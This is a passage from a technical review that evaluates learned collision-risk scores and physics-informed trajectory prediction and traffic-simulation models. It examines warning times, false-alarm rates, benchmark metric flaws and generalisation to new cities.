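The false-alarm rows are averages over thresholds that catch between 90% and 100% of dangerous sequences. The network kept most of its advantage on the new dataset, which is encouraging for a model trained on so few events. The SHRP2 sample is probably small, though, given how few crashes Jiao and colleagues could use. The new network and GSSM also had the same percentage of correct alarms (93.7%) when catching at least 90% of crashes.

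The warning times come from thresholds at which at least 90% of alarms are correct. This requirement is weaker than it sounds because more than half of the 100-Car sequences are dangerous. A model that caught all 180 dangerous sequences could also raise false alarms in 20 safe ones, or 16% of the safe sequences, and still meet the limit. If each safe sequence lasted 10 s, there would be about one false alarm per minute of safe driving.

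### What the physics pairs contribute

Li and colleagues also trained the network on each source separately, using up to 60% of the 100-Car events. On the false-alarm measure in the table, the network scored 90.9% with time pairs, 89.6% with pairs of dangerous and normal events, and about 61% with physics pairs. Random guessing would score 5%, so the network did learn something from the physics pairs, but with those pairs alone it did worse than TTC, which needs no training.

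This makes sense, because a physics pair shows only whether risk rises or falls as one variable changes. It can't show whether a 20 m gap closing at 3 m/s is riskier than a 30 m gap closing at 5 m/s, since both variables differ. TTC ranks the two by a fixed ratio, gap divided by closing speed (6.7 s against 6 s), while pairs from real events let the network learn its own trade-off.

Combining sources raised the average score from 65.5% with one source to 95.6% with all three plus pairs from a traffic simulator. But Li and colleagues report combinations only as averages by the number of sources, so we can't tell how much the physics pairs add once the other two sources are present. Performance with the physics pairs improved fastest when there was little data, which is when they seem most likely to be useful.

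Existing safety formulas may be a better way to add physics. Li and colleagues combined GSSM with two older measures, one based on the time between two road users passing the same spot and the other on the evasive action needed. With only nine adjustable numbers, the combination scored 96.5% on the 100-Car data, almost as high as the full network, but its average warning time was shorter, at 3.58 s.

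### Making risk rise towards a collision

Dashcam videos are easier to collect than precise vehicle tracks, but they contain no measured gaps or speeds. *RiskProp* (Zou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) assumes that risk generally rises before a collision, and uses this assumption in place of physical measurements. It labels the collision frame 1 and the first frame of the training clip 0, and leaves the frames in between unlabelled. In videos without an accident, it labels every frame 0.

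Two extra losses fill in the unlabelled frames. The future-frame loss pulls each frame's score towards the network's own score for the next frame, which it holds fixed. The high score at the collision therefore spreads backwards, one frame at a time. The other loss compares two frames from the same accident video:

penalty = max(0, earlier score − later score + margin)

margin = 0.01 × time apart × confidence

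Confidence is higher when the two scores are far from the average score for accident videos. For example, if the score falls from 0.60 to 0.55 over half the clip and the average is 0.40, the confidence is 0.35. If time apart means the share of the clip between the frames, the margin is 0.002 and the penalty is 0.052.

The margin makes the rule stricter, although Zou and colleagues call it a tolerance. To avoid a penalty, the later score has to exceed the earlier one by that amount. In this example, the margin is too small to matter. The score can still dip briefly, mainly because the constraint is soft and compares only frames at least a tenth of the clip apart.

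The table shows the average share of accidents predicted between 0.5 and 2 s ahead, at false-alarm rates of up to 10%. CAP contains 11,727 accident videos, mostly from the internet, and Nexar contains 1,500 dashcam clips.

| Version | CAP | Nexar |
|---|---|---|
| Collision labels only | 0.358 | 0.298 |
| With the rising-risk rule | 0.383 | 0.302 |
| With the future-frame loss | 0.474 | 0.453 |
| With both | 0.483 | 0.472 |
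| Best earlier method | 0.401 | 0.393 |

RiskProp clearly beat the earlier methods, but most of the gain came from the future-frame loss. Adding the rising-risk rule to that loss raised the scores by only 0.009 and 0.019. RiskProp's average warning time was 1.21 s on CAP and 0.96 s on Nexar, about 0.1 s longer than that of the best earlier method on each dataset.

A false-alarm rate of 10% would still be far too high in a car. The test clips are half a second long, so a minute of safe driving contains 120 of them and could trigger up to 12 false alarms, although neighbouring alarms would often merge. *Accident Anticipation via Temporal Occurrence Prediction* (Zhao, Zou and colleagues, 2025), by some of the same researchers, describes more than one false alarm per minute as unacceptable.

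Zou and colleagues don't compare RiskProp with TTC. In the closest comparison, Goldshmidt and colleagues at the dashcam company Nexar tested a simple system that sounds an alarm when a detected object comes too close. Its AUROC was 0.64 on Nexar's videos, against 0.88 for their own video network trained on the public part of the data. This suggests that video networks can outperform simple distance rules, but a system with radar and a proper TTC calculation would be harder to beat.

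### How warning times become inflated

A long warning time can be a sign of a bad model. Goldshmidt and colleagues ran two older video networks on the Nexar data and found average warning times of 9.8 and 9.1 s, but AUROCs of 0.54 and 0.48, which is about chance. Those networks were raising alarms more or less at random, and a random alarm ten seconds before a crash still counts as a ten-second warning.

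Zhao and colleagues therefore count only alarms that come after a human annotator first saw something abnormal. That caps the average warning time on CAP at 1.86 s. Zou and colleagues use the same rule, so their 1.21 s was measured fairly strictly.

The studies based on vehicle tracks measure warning time differently. Jiao and colleagues measure it from the last change from safe to unsafe before impact, so an early alarm that stops doesn't count. Li and colleagues measure it from the first alarm in the sequence, even if the score later drops below the threshold. Their 5.96 s on SHRP2 crashes is therefore not comparable with the 2.60 s that Jiao and colleagues report for GSSM. Goldshmidt and colleagues suspect that people who see danger more than 3.47 s before a crash are reacting to normal variations in traffic. Li and colleagues' network may have found early signs that people miss, but part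 of its 5.96 s probably comes from alarms unrelated to the eventual crash.

Another problem with dashcam tests is that many of the accidents don't involve the car with the camera. Goldshmidt and colleagues found that this was true of 92% of the accidents they kept from one popular dataset and of over 40% in two others, both of which supplied videos to CAP. A model trained on such videos can learn to raise an alarm for a crash two lanes away.

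### Unusual is not the same as dangerous

GSSM measures how rare a spacing is, so a fixed threshold flags the same share of moments in every context. In one analysis, Jiao and colleagues use a threshold of 2.52, which flags the tightest 0.2% of spacings. In the running example, that would trigger an alarm at 12.7 m. If the fitted distributions are right, the share is 0.2% both in a slow queue and in a fast approach on a wet road. The score can therefore pick out the riskiest moments within a context, but it can't show that one context is more dangerous than another.

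It also reflects drivers' bad habits. If drivers in the example typically left 20 m instead of 40 m, a spacing of 15 m would score 0.4 instead of 2.0, although the cars would need the same braking to avoid a crash. Laughter's projection of emergency braking suggests that such habits are common.

Li and colleagues raise the same objection and partly address it by using events that really were dangerous in their pairs. However, their safe sequences exclude any braking harder than 1.5 m/s², and Jiao and colleagues apply a similar filter. So neither test shows how often the scores produce false alarms during firm but routine braking, when drivers would probably notice them most.

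### When the driver brakes

Time pairs and RiskProp both assume that later moments are riskier than earlier ones. That assumption is reasonable in a crash that nobody tries to avoid, but a driver who brakes in time can reduce the danger while the cars are still getting closer.

TTC can miss this too. If the leader holds its speed, the braking needed to avoid a crash (DRAC) starts to fall as soon as the follower brakes harder than DRAC, but TTC keeps falling until the follower brakes at twice DRAC. In the running example, both measures fall at first if the follower brakes at between 0.42 and 0.83 m/s². After 2 s of braking at 0.6 m/s², DRAC has dropped from 0.42 to 0.34 m/s², but TTC has also dropped, from 6 to 5.6 s, which looks like rising danger.

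*Driving risk emerges from the required two-dimensional joint evasive acceleration* (Cheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measures risk by evasive acceleration, the smallest constant relative acceleration between two cars, in any direction, that would prevent a collision. In the running example it is only about 0.1 m/s², because a sideways shift of one car's width within 6 s is enough. The measure ignores whether there is room to swerve. In a real case where two cars merged at an intersection, evasive acceleration peaked at 1.21 m/s² and began to fall once one driver braked at 1.42 m/s². Two-dimensional TTC kept falling until it reached 1.64 s, when evasive acceleration was already down to 0.07 m/s². TTC then jumped to infinity because the predicted paths no longer met.

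This is a serious problem for time pairs, because almost all the reconstructed 100-Car events are near-crashes, in which somebody's evasive action worked. The pairs run up to the moment when the vehicles were closest, and the loss pushes the network to give that moment the highest risk score, even though the danger may already have passed. Still, in one recorded crash, the trained network's score dipped when the two vehicles' speeds became more similar and rose again afterwards, so it didn't simply rise as impact approached.

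### Near-crashes and crashes

Near-crashes made up 96% of the events in the main GSSM test. A driver who avoids a crash has usually had time to react, so a test on near-crashes may favour events that develop slowly enough for a useful warning.

Cheng and colleagues tested warnings on 658 reconstructed crashes. They set each measure's threshold using 44,180 close encounters that didn't end in a crash, and counted an alarm only if it lasted until just before impact. The table shows the median warning times.

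| Encounters with a false alarm | TTC | Two-dimensional TTC | Evasive acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.7 s | 1.5 s | 1.8 s |
| 1% | 0.4 s | 0.6 s | 1.2 s |
| 0.5% | 0.3 s | 0.5 s | 1.1 s |

Drivers typically need 1 to 1.3 s to respond to an obstacle, according to studies that Jiao and colleagues cite, so with false alarms limited to 1%, both forms of TTC warned too late in most of these crashes. The median of 2.83 s for two-dimensional TTC in the SHRP2 test looks very optimistic beside this result, but the tests differ in how thresholds were set as well as in the share of crashes. Cheng and colleagues set theirs on close encounters, which are harder to tell from crashes than the safe periods in SHRP2.

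Evasive acceleration needs no training data, and it gave the earliest warnings of the seven measures compared. None of the other six was a learned score, so it is unknown whether GSSM or a network trained on pairs would have warned earlier in the same crashes.

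## Do physically plausible models predict better in new conditions?

Physically plausible models sometimes predict better in new conditions, but the evidence is thin. One model with built-in vehicle physics predicted clearly better in unfamiliar cities after training on a single city, but only slightly better after training on six. In simulation benchmarks, models with and without built-in motion limits get almost the same scores. The question is hard to settle partly because the usual score, average position error, is a poor guide to whether a car could or would follow the predicted path.

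### Equal error, different driving

Suppose a recorded car drives straight ahead at 10 m/s for 5 s. One model predicts that the car drifts steadily to the left and ends 1 m from its recorded position. Another gets the forward position right at every 0.1 s step, but places the car alternately 0.5 m to the left and 0.5 m to the right of its recorded position.

Both predictions have an average error of about 0.5 m, but the zigzag's final error is 0.5 m, compared with 1 m for the drifting path. Any driver could follow the drifting path, but following the zigzag would require a sideways acceleration of 200 m/s², about 25 times what tyres can supply on dry asphalt.

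Real violations are usually much smaller, and over a few seconds they hardly matter. But *VectorWorld* (2026), which simulates drives of a kilometre or more, warns that small violations build up at each step until they dominate the result.

### Tests of plausibility

Researchers use four main kinds of test, and a poor model can do well on any of them.

| Test | What it measures | How to score well without driving well | Effect of noisy recordings |
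|---|---|---|---|
| Infeasible paths | Share of paths that exceed a limit on curvature or acceleration | Always predict a straight line at constant speed | Recorded paths fail too |
| Wrong-signed responses | Share of states where the output moves the wrong way as, say, the gap grows | Give the same output in every state | A network fitted to noise has tiny slopes of random sign, which count as much as large ones |
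| Collisions and road departures | Share of simulated road users that hit something or leave the road | Stop the car | Tracking errors make recorded vehicles overlap or leave the road |
| Distance between distributions | How far the predicted spread of acceleration or TTC differs from the recorded one | Produce the right values at the wrong times | A model gains by copying the noise |

Recorded driving data can be considerably noisy. In *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, Cornelisse checked 5,000 scenes from Waymo's motion dataset. According to the data, 4.2% of the recorded paths included a collision and 16.3% left the road. Because the dataset contains ordinary driving, nearly all of those collisions must be labelling errors. Baden and colleagues found a similar problem in Argoverse 2.

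In *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents*, Lu, Zhu and Wang (2026) built a simulator whose users can make drivers safer or faster. They warn that a score for how well this control works needs separate plausibility checks, because a simulated driver can earn a good score by stopping the car.

### Do accurate models behave like drivers?

Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2022) made an early attempt to answer this question in *Beyond RMSE*. They trained three predictors on the NGSIM recordings of two Californian highways, US-101 and I-80. Each predictor used 3 s of motion to predict the next 5 s.

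| Model | How it predicts | RMSE at 1 s | RMSE at 5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSP-LSTM | Recurrent network that also receives the tracks of nearby vehicles | 0.57 m | 4.49 m |
| IPBT | Networks that combine candidate paths and speed profiles, then revise them to account for collisions | 1.16 m | 5.62 m |
| BIP-KM | Infers the driver's goal and plans a drivable path to it, ignoring other vehicles | 0.59 m | 6.21 m |

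All three models almost perfectly reproduced which vehicle goes through a merging point first. This test is easy because a vehicle with a clear lead nearly always goes first, and even the model that ignores other vehicles passed it.

Lane changes were harder to predict. On US-101, drivers moved over more often when a merging car was due to reach the merging point within a second of them. The pattern was statistically significant 5 s before the merge, and none of the models reproduced it. CSP-LSTM had the lowest position error but predicted the fewest of these lane changes on both highways.

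The researchers also looked at drivers moving into a faster lane as TTC to the car ahead fell. CSP-LSTM and BIP-KM reproduced this fairly well on US-101. On the more congested I-80, all three models failed to reproduce it except when predicting only 1 s ahead.

To measure collision avoidance, the researchers drew a 0.3 m margin around every vehicle and counted how often another vehicle entered it. Vehicles entered this margin in under 1% of interactions, but generally more often in the predictions than in the recordings. BIP-KM's limits on steering and acceleration didn't give it human-like spacing.

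The study shows that position error is a poor guide to behaviour, but its method probably makes the models look worse than they are. It uses only each model's most likely forecast. A model that correctly gives each of 100 drivers a 10% chance of changing lanes will have no lane changes in its most likely forecasts, although about ten of the drivers will make one. The other vehicles also move as recorded, so in dense traffic a position error of a few metres can make vehicles overlap even if the predicted behaviour is sensible. The human courtesy pattern was significant in only one of ten comparisons (p = 0.037), which could easily be due to chance.

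### How simulation benchmarks score realism

The best-known current benchmark is the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge. According to Waymo's *Sim Agents* page, a model receives about 1 s of recorded traffic and simulates 32 continuations of 8 s each, controlling every car, cyclist and pedestrian. The score depends on how probable the recorded future is under the distribution of simulated ones. Entrants submit positions and headings, and the benchmark doesn't impose a motion model.

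Pei, Shi and Shen (2025), in *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, list the weights used in the score. Speeds, accelerations and turning count for 20%. Interactions count for 45%, including 25% for collisions and 10% for time to collision (TTC). Following the map counts for the other 35%, most of it for staying on the road.

Cornelisse says the benchmark pools the values from all time steps, which discards their timing, though Waymo's page describes a separate estimate for each step. Suppose a recorded car holds 10 m/s for 4 s and then brakes at 2 m/s² for 4 s. One simulator reproduces this exactly, while another has the car brake first and then hold its speed. In both simulations, acceleration is zero half the time and −2 m/s² the other half, so pooling gives them the same acceleration score. Yet the second simulator's car ends up 32 m too far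 back. The speed score would reveal this particular error.

The example also shows why a perfect copy doesn't score 1. Each recorded acceleration matches only half of the simulated values, so its probability is 0.5. On a cleaned set of scenes, Cornelisse found that the recorded paths themselves scored 0.820 and a random driver scored 0.454.

### Do built-in motion limits raise the score?

*KiGRAS* (Zhao, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct comparison. Its network chooses an acceleration and a turning rate for each road user, and a kinematic model converts these into positions. The competing SMART models choose from a set of short movements taken from recordings. Scores in the table can't be compared between the two years because Waymo changed the metrics.

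| Year and model | Source of motion knowledge | Parameters | Overall score | Motion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, KiGRAS | Kinematic model | 0.7 million | 0.7597 | 0.4691 |
| 2024, SMART (small) | Recorded movements | 7 million | 0.7591 | 0.4759 |
| 2024, SMART (large) | Recorded movements | 96 million | 0.7564 | 0.4769 |
| 2025, SMART-R1 | Recorded movements | 7 million | 0.7858 | 0.4944 |
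| 2025, TrajTok | Movements shaped by rules | 10 million | 0.7852 | 0.4887 |

The kinematic model seems to reduce the number of parameters needed rather than raise the score. KiGRAS matched the small SMART model with a tenth as many parameters, although the two networks also differ in other ways. Surprisingly, both models with built-in rules had slightly lower motion scores. Pei and colleagues think the rules make TrajTok's movements less human-like. Noise in the recordings may also contribute, as it probably did for *TPK*.

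The two groups also differ less than they seem to. SMART's vocabulary of recorded movements already excludes most impossible ones, so SMART also has a feasibility prior, learned from data. KiGRAS limits turning to 1.5 radians per second regardless of speed, which would let a stationary car rotate.

SMART-R1 led the leaderboard when Pei and colleagues submitted it in 2025, but the eight models they compare all score between 0.7814 and 0.7858. Such small differences don't show whether motion limits help. SMART-R1 used the benchmark's own score as its training reward, as did *RLFTSim* (2026), another of the eight. Waymo held no formal competition in 2026, but the leaderboards remain open, according to its *Challenges* page.

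### Safer driving can look less realistic

Cornelisse took 5,000 recorded scenes and marked every path as free of collisions and road departures, to represent a driver who behaves like a person but never makes a mistake. This driver scored 0.72, which would have placed it 35th of 36 on the leaderboard. When a labelling error makes a recorded car appear to leave the road, a simulated car loses points for staying on the road.

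Tests of real models show a similar conflict. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) trained drivers by letting them practise against copies of themselves. These drivers scored 0.68, or 0.725 when training also kept them close to human behaviour. A SMART model trained on 52 days of human driving scored 0.755, although it collided more often and completed fewer of its tasks.

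In *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling*, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested rule-based checks on safety, traffic law and feasible motion by using them to steer an already trained SMART model towards better choices.

| | Without rules | With rules |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 4.7% | 4.2% |
| Road departures | 12.5% | 12.6% |
| Overall realism | 0.7647 | 0.7611 |
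| Average position error, best simulation | 1.99 m | 2.37 m |

The rules prevented about a tenth of the collisions but made the simulation match the recordings less closely. *Apollo World* (2026) reports a similar trade-off with reinforcement learning, which cut collisions from 1.51% to 0.60% but raised the average position error from 0.74 to 0.78 m. Someone testing an automated car in simulation would probably accept an extra 4 cm of error in exchange for fewer collisions.

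### Unseen cities

Vehicles obey the same physics everywhere, so a model that relies on it should lose less accuracy in a new city. *A Generalizable Physics-guided Causal Model for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving* (Zong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this by training and evaluating on different datasets.

The model first generates several rough paths with a bicycle model, then refines them using information about the scene. A second component is meant to separate map features that hold in every city from those specific to one city. During training, it replaces half of the map information with random noise and penalises the model if its prediction changes.

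The table shows the average displacement error over 6 s for the best of six forecasts, averaged over three training runs. Wayformer, a neural predictor without a motion model, had the lowest error of the eight competitors in both tests.

| Training data | Test data | Physics-guided model | Wayformer | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh, 35,058 scenes | Boston and Singapore | 0.897 m | 1.036 m | 13% |
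| Six other US cities, about 49,000 scenes | Boston, Singapore, Las Vegas and Pittsburgh | 0.720 m | 0.745 m | 3% |

Zong and colleagues also removed each component in turn in the first test.

| Version | Error |
|---|---|
| Full model | 0.853 m |
| Without the bicycle model | 1.010 m |
| Without the map component | 1.031 m |
| Without either | 1.484 m |

So the bicycle model helped about as much as a component unrelated to physics. But the result is sensitive to how much map information is preserved. When the researchers preserved 40% or 60% instead of half, the error rose to 0.999 or 0.972 m, which removes most of the advantage over Wayformer. They chose half because it worked best on the Boston and Singapore dataset, which is also the test dataset, so the conditions weren't entirely new to the model's designers.

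The final paths are also not guaranteed to be physically feasible, because the bicycle model supplies only the starting point and the network's last layer can output any positions. Zong and colleagues describe the paths as smoother, but they show this with a few examples and don't count how many paths are infeasible.

One of the competitors, APE, falls back on a constant-speed forecast when its network's prediction appears unreliable. Its error of 3.655 m in the first test does not necessarily show that simple physics failed, because its scores imply that it returned a single forecast with full confidence, while the main figures for the other models use the best of six forecasts.

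### Unfamiliar road types

A new type of road can affect predictions more than a new city. In *STEP*, Schumann and colleagues also tested their four predictors on the German roundabouts after training them only on Argoverse 2, which comes mostly from American streets. The table gives displacement errors for the best of six forecasts. The last column shows how well the models trained only on Argoverse 2 predicted who would go first.

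| Predictor | American data only | With brief extra training on roundabouts | Roundabouts only | AUROC, American data only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 3.06 m | 1.82 m | 1.74 m | 0.984 |
| Wayformer | 3.21 m | 1.27 m | 1.36 m | 0.978 |
| AutoBot | 5.00 m | 1.88 m | 1.65 m | 0.974 |
| FJMP | 5.81 m | 2.61 m | 2.02 m | 0.966 |

Models trained without roundabout data had position errors about two to three times as large as those of models trained on roundabouts, but they ranked gaps nearly as well. This may be because the decision depends mostly on distance and speed, which mean the same thing on any road, while positions depend on the shape of the roundabout.

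The test included no physics-guided model, so it doesn't show whether a motion model would have reduced the loss. A kinematic layer would keep the paths drivable, but it contains no information about which way traffic goes around a roundabout. Brief extra training on local data removed most of the loss, and for Wayformer it gave a lower error than training on roundabouts alone.

### Can more data replace the physics?

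The advantage of Zong and colleagues' model shrank from 13% to 3% when the training data came from six cities instead of one. They suggest that with enough data, ordinary networks learn patterns that also apply in new places. Variety may matter more than quantity, since the second training set had only about 40% more scenes. The test cities also changed, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. The researchers used only a tenth of the Waymo training scenes, and a test with all of them could show whether any advantage remains.

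This fits the earlier car-following experiments, in which a physics loss helped most when there were few recordings.

More parameters evidently don't replace physical knowledge on this benchmark. The SMART model with 96 million parameters scored slightly lower than the one with 7 million, and GUMP, with 523 million, scored only 0.7431. However, the models in each comparison also differ in ways other than size.

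Some errors also persist no matter how much similar data is added. Wang and colleagues describe a car that brakes for an obstacle beyond the range of the recording vehicle's sensors. The recording contains the braking but not its cause, so a simulator learns that cars sometimes stop for no reason. More recordings from the same kind of vehicle wouldn't correct this error, and neither would a motion model, because an unexplained stop is physically possible.

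### What a fair comparison needs

A convincing test would train the same network with and without one piece of physical knowledge, keeping its size, inputs, data and training time fixed. Both versions would get the same number of tuning attempts, on sites absent from the training and test data. The choice of inputs can matter more than the physics. Schumann and colleagues found that ADAPT's displacement error on Argoverse 2 was 0.730 m with four readings per second and 0.856 m with ten.

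If a model contains several priors, removing them one at a time shows what each contributes. It also helps to compare the model with a version that replaces a physical prior with a non-physical one, such as a general smoothing penalty instead of a monotonic constraint. If both versions improve equally, the improvement didn't come from the physics.

The split between training and test data should match the claim. Frames from the same drive are nearly identical, so a random split mainly tests memorization. To claim that a car-following model works for new drivers, researchers need to test it on drivers whose data were kept entirely out of training. To claim that it works in new places, they need to do the same with sites.

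Repeated training runs are essential for confirming gains of a few per cent. Schumann and colleagues trained each predictor nine times on different parts of Argoverse 2. In a single run, FJMP had looked best at jointly predicting several road users, but across the nine runs it was sometimes better and sometimes worse than Wayformer. If results varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.03 m, the difference between two three-run averages would have a standard error of 0.024 m, about as large as the 0.025 m advantage in Zong and colleagues' second test. Twelve runs per version would halve that standard error.

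Finally, the models should drive in a closed loop among vehicles that react to them. Researchers should report collisions, infeasible paths, response directions and realism separately, because in a combined score a gain in one can hide a loss in another. They should also give the same figures for the recordings. Without that baseline, a collision rate of 4.7% could seem alarming, even though Cornelisse found a rate of 4.2% in recordings of ordinary driving.
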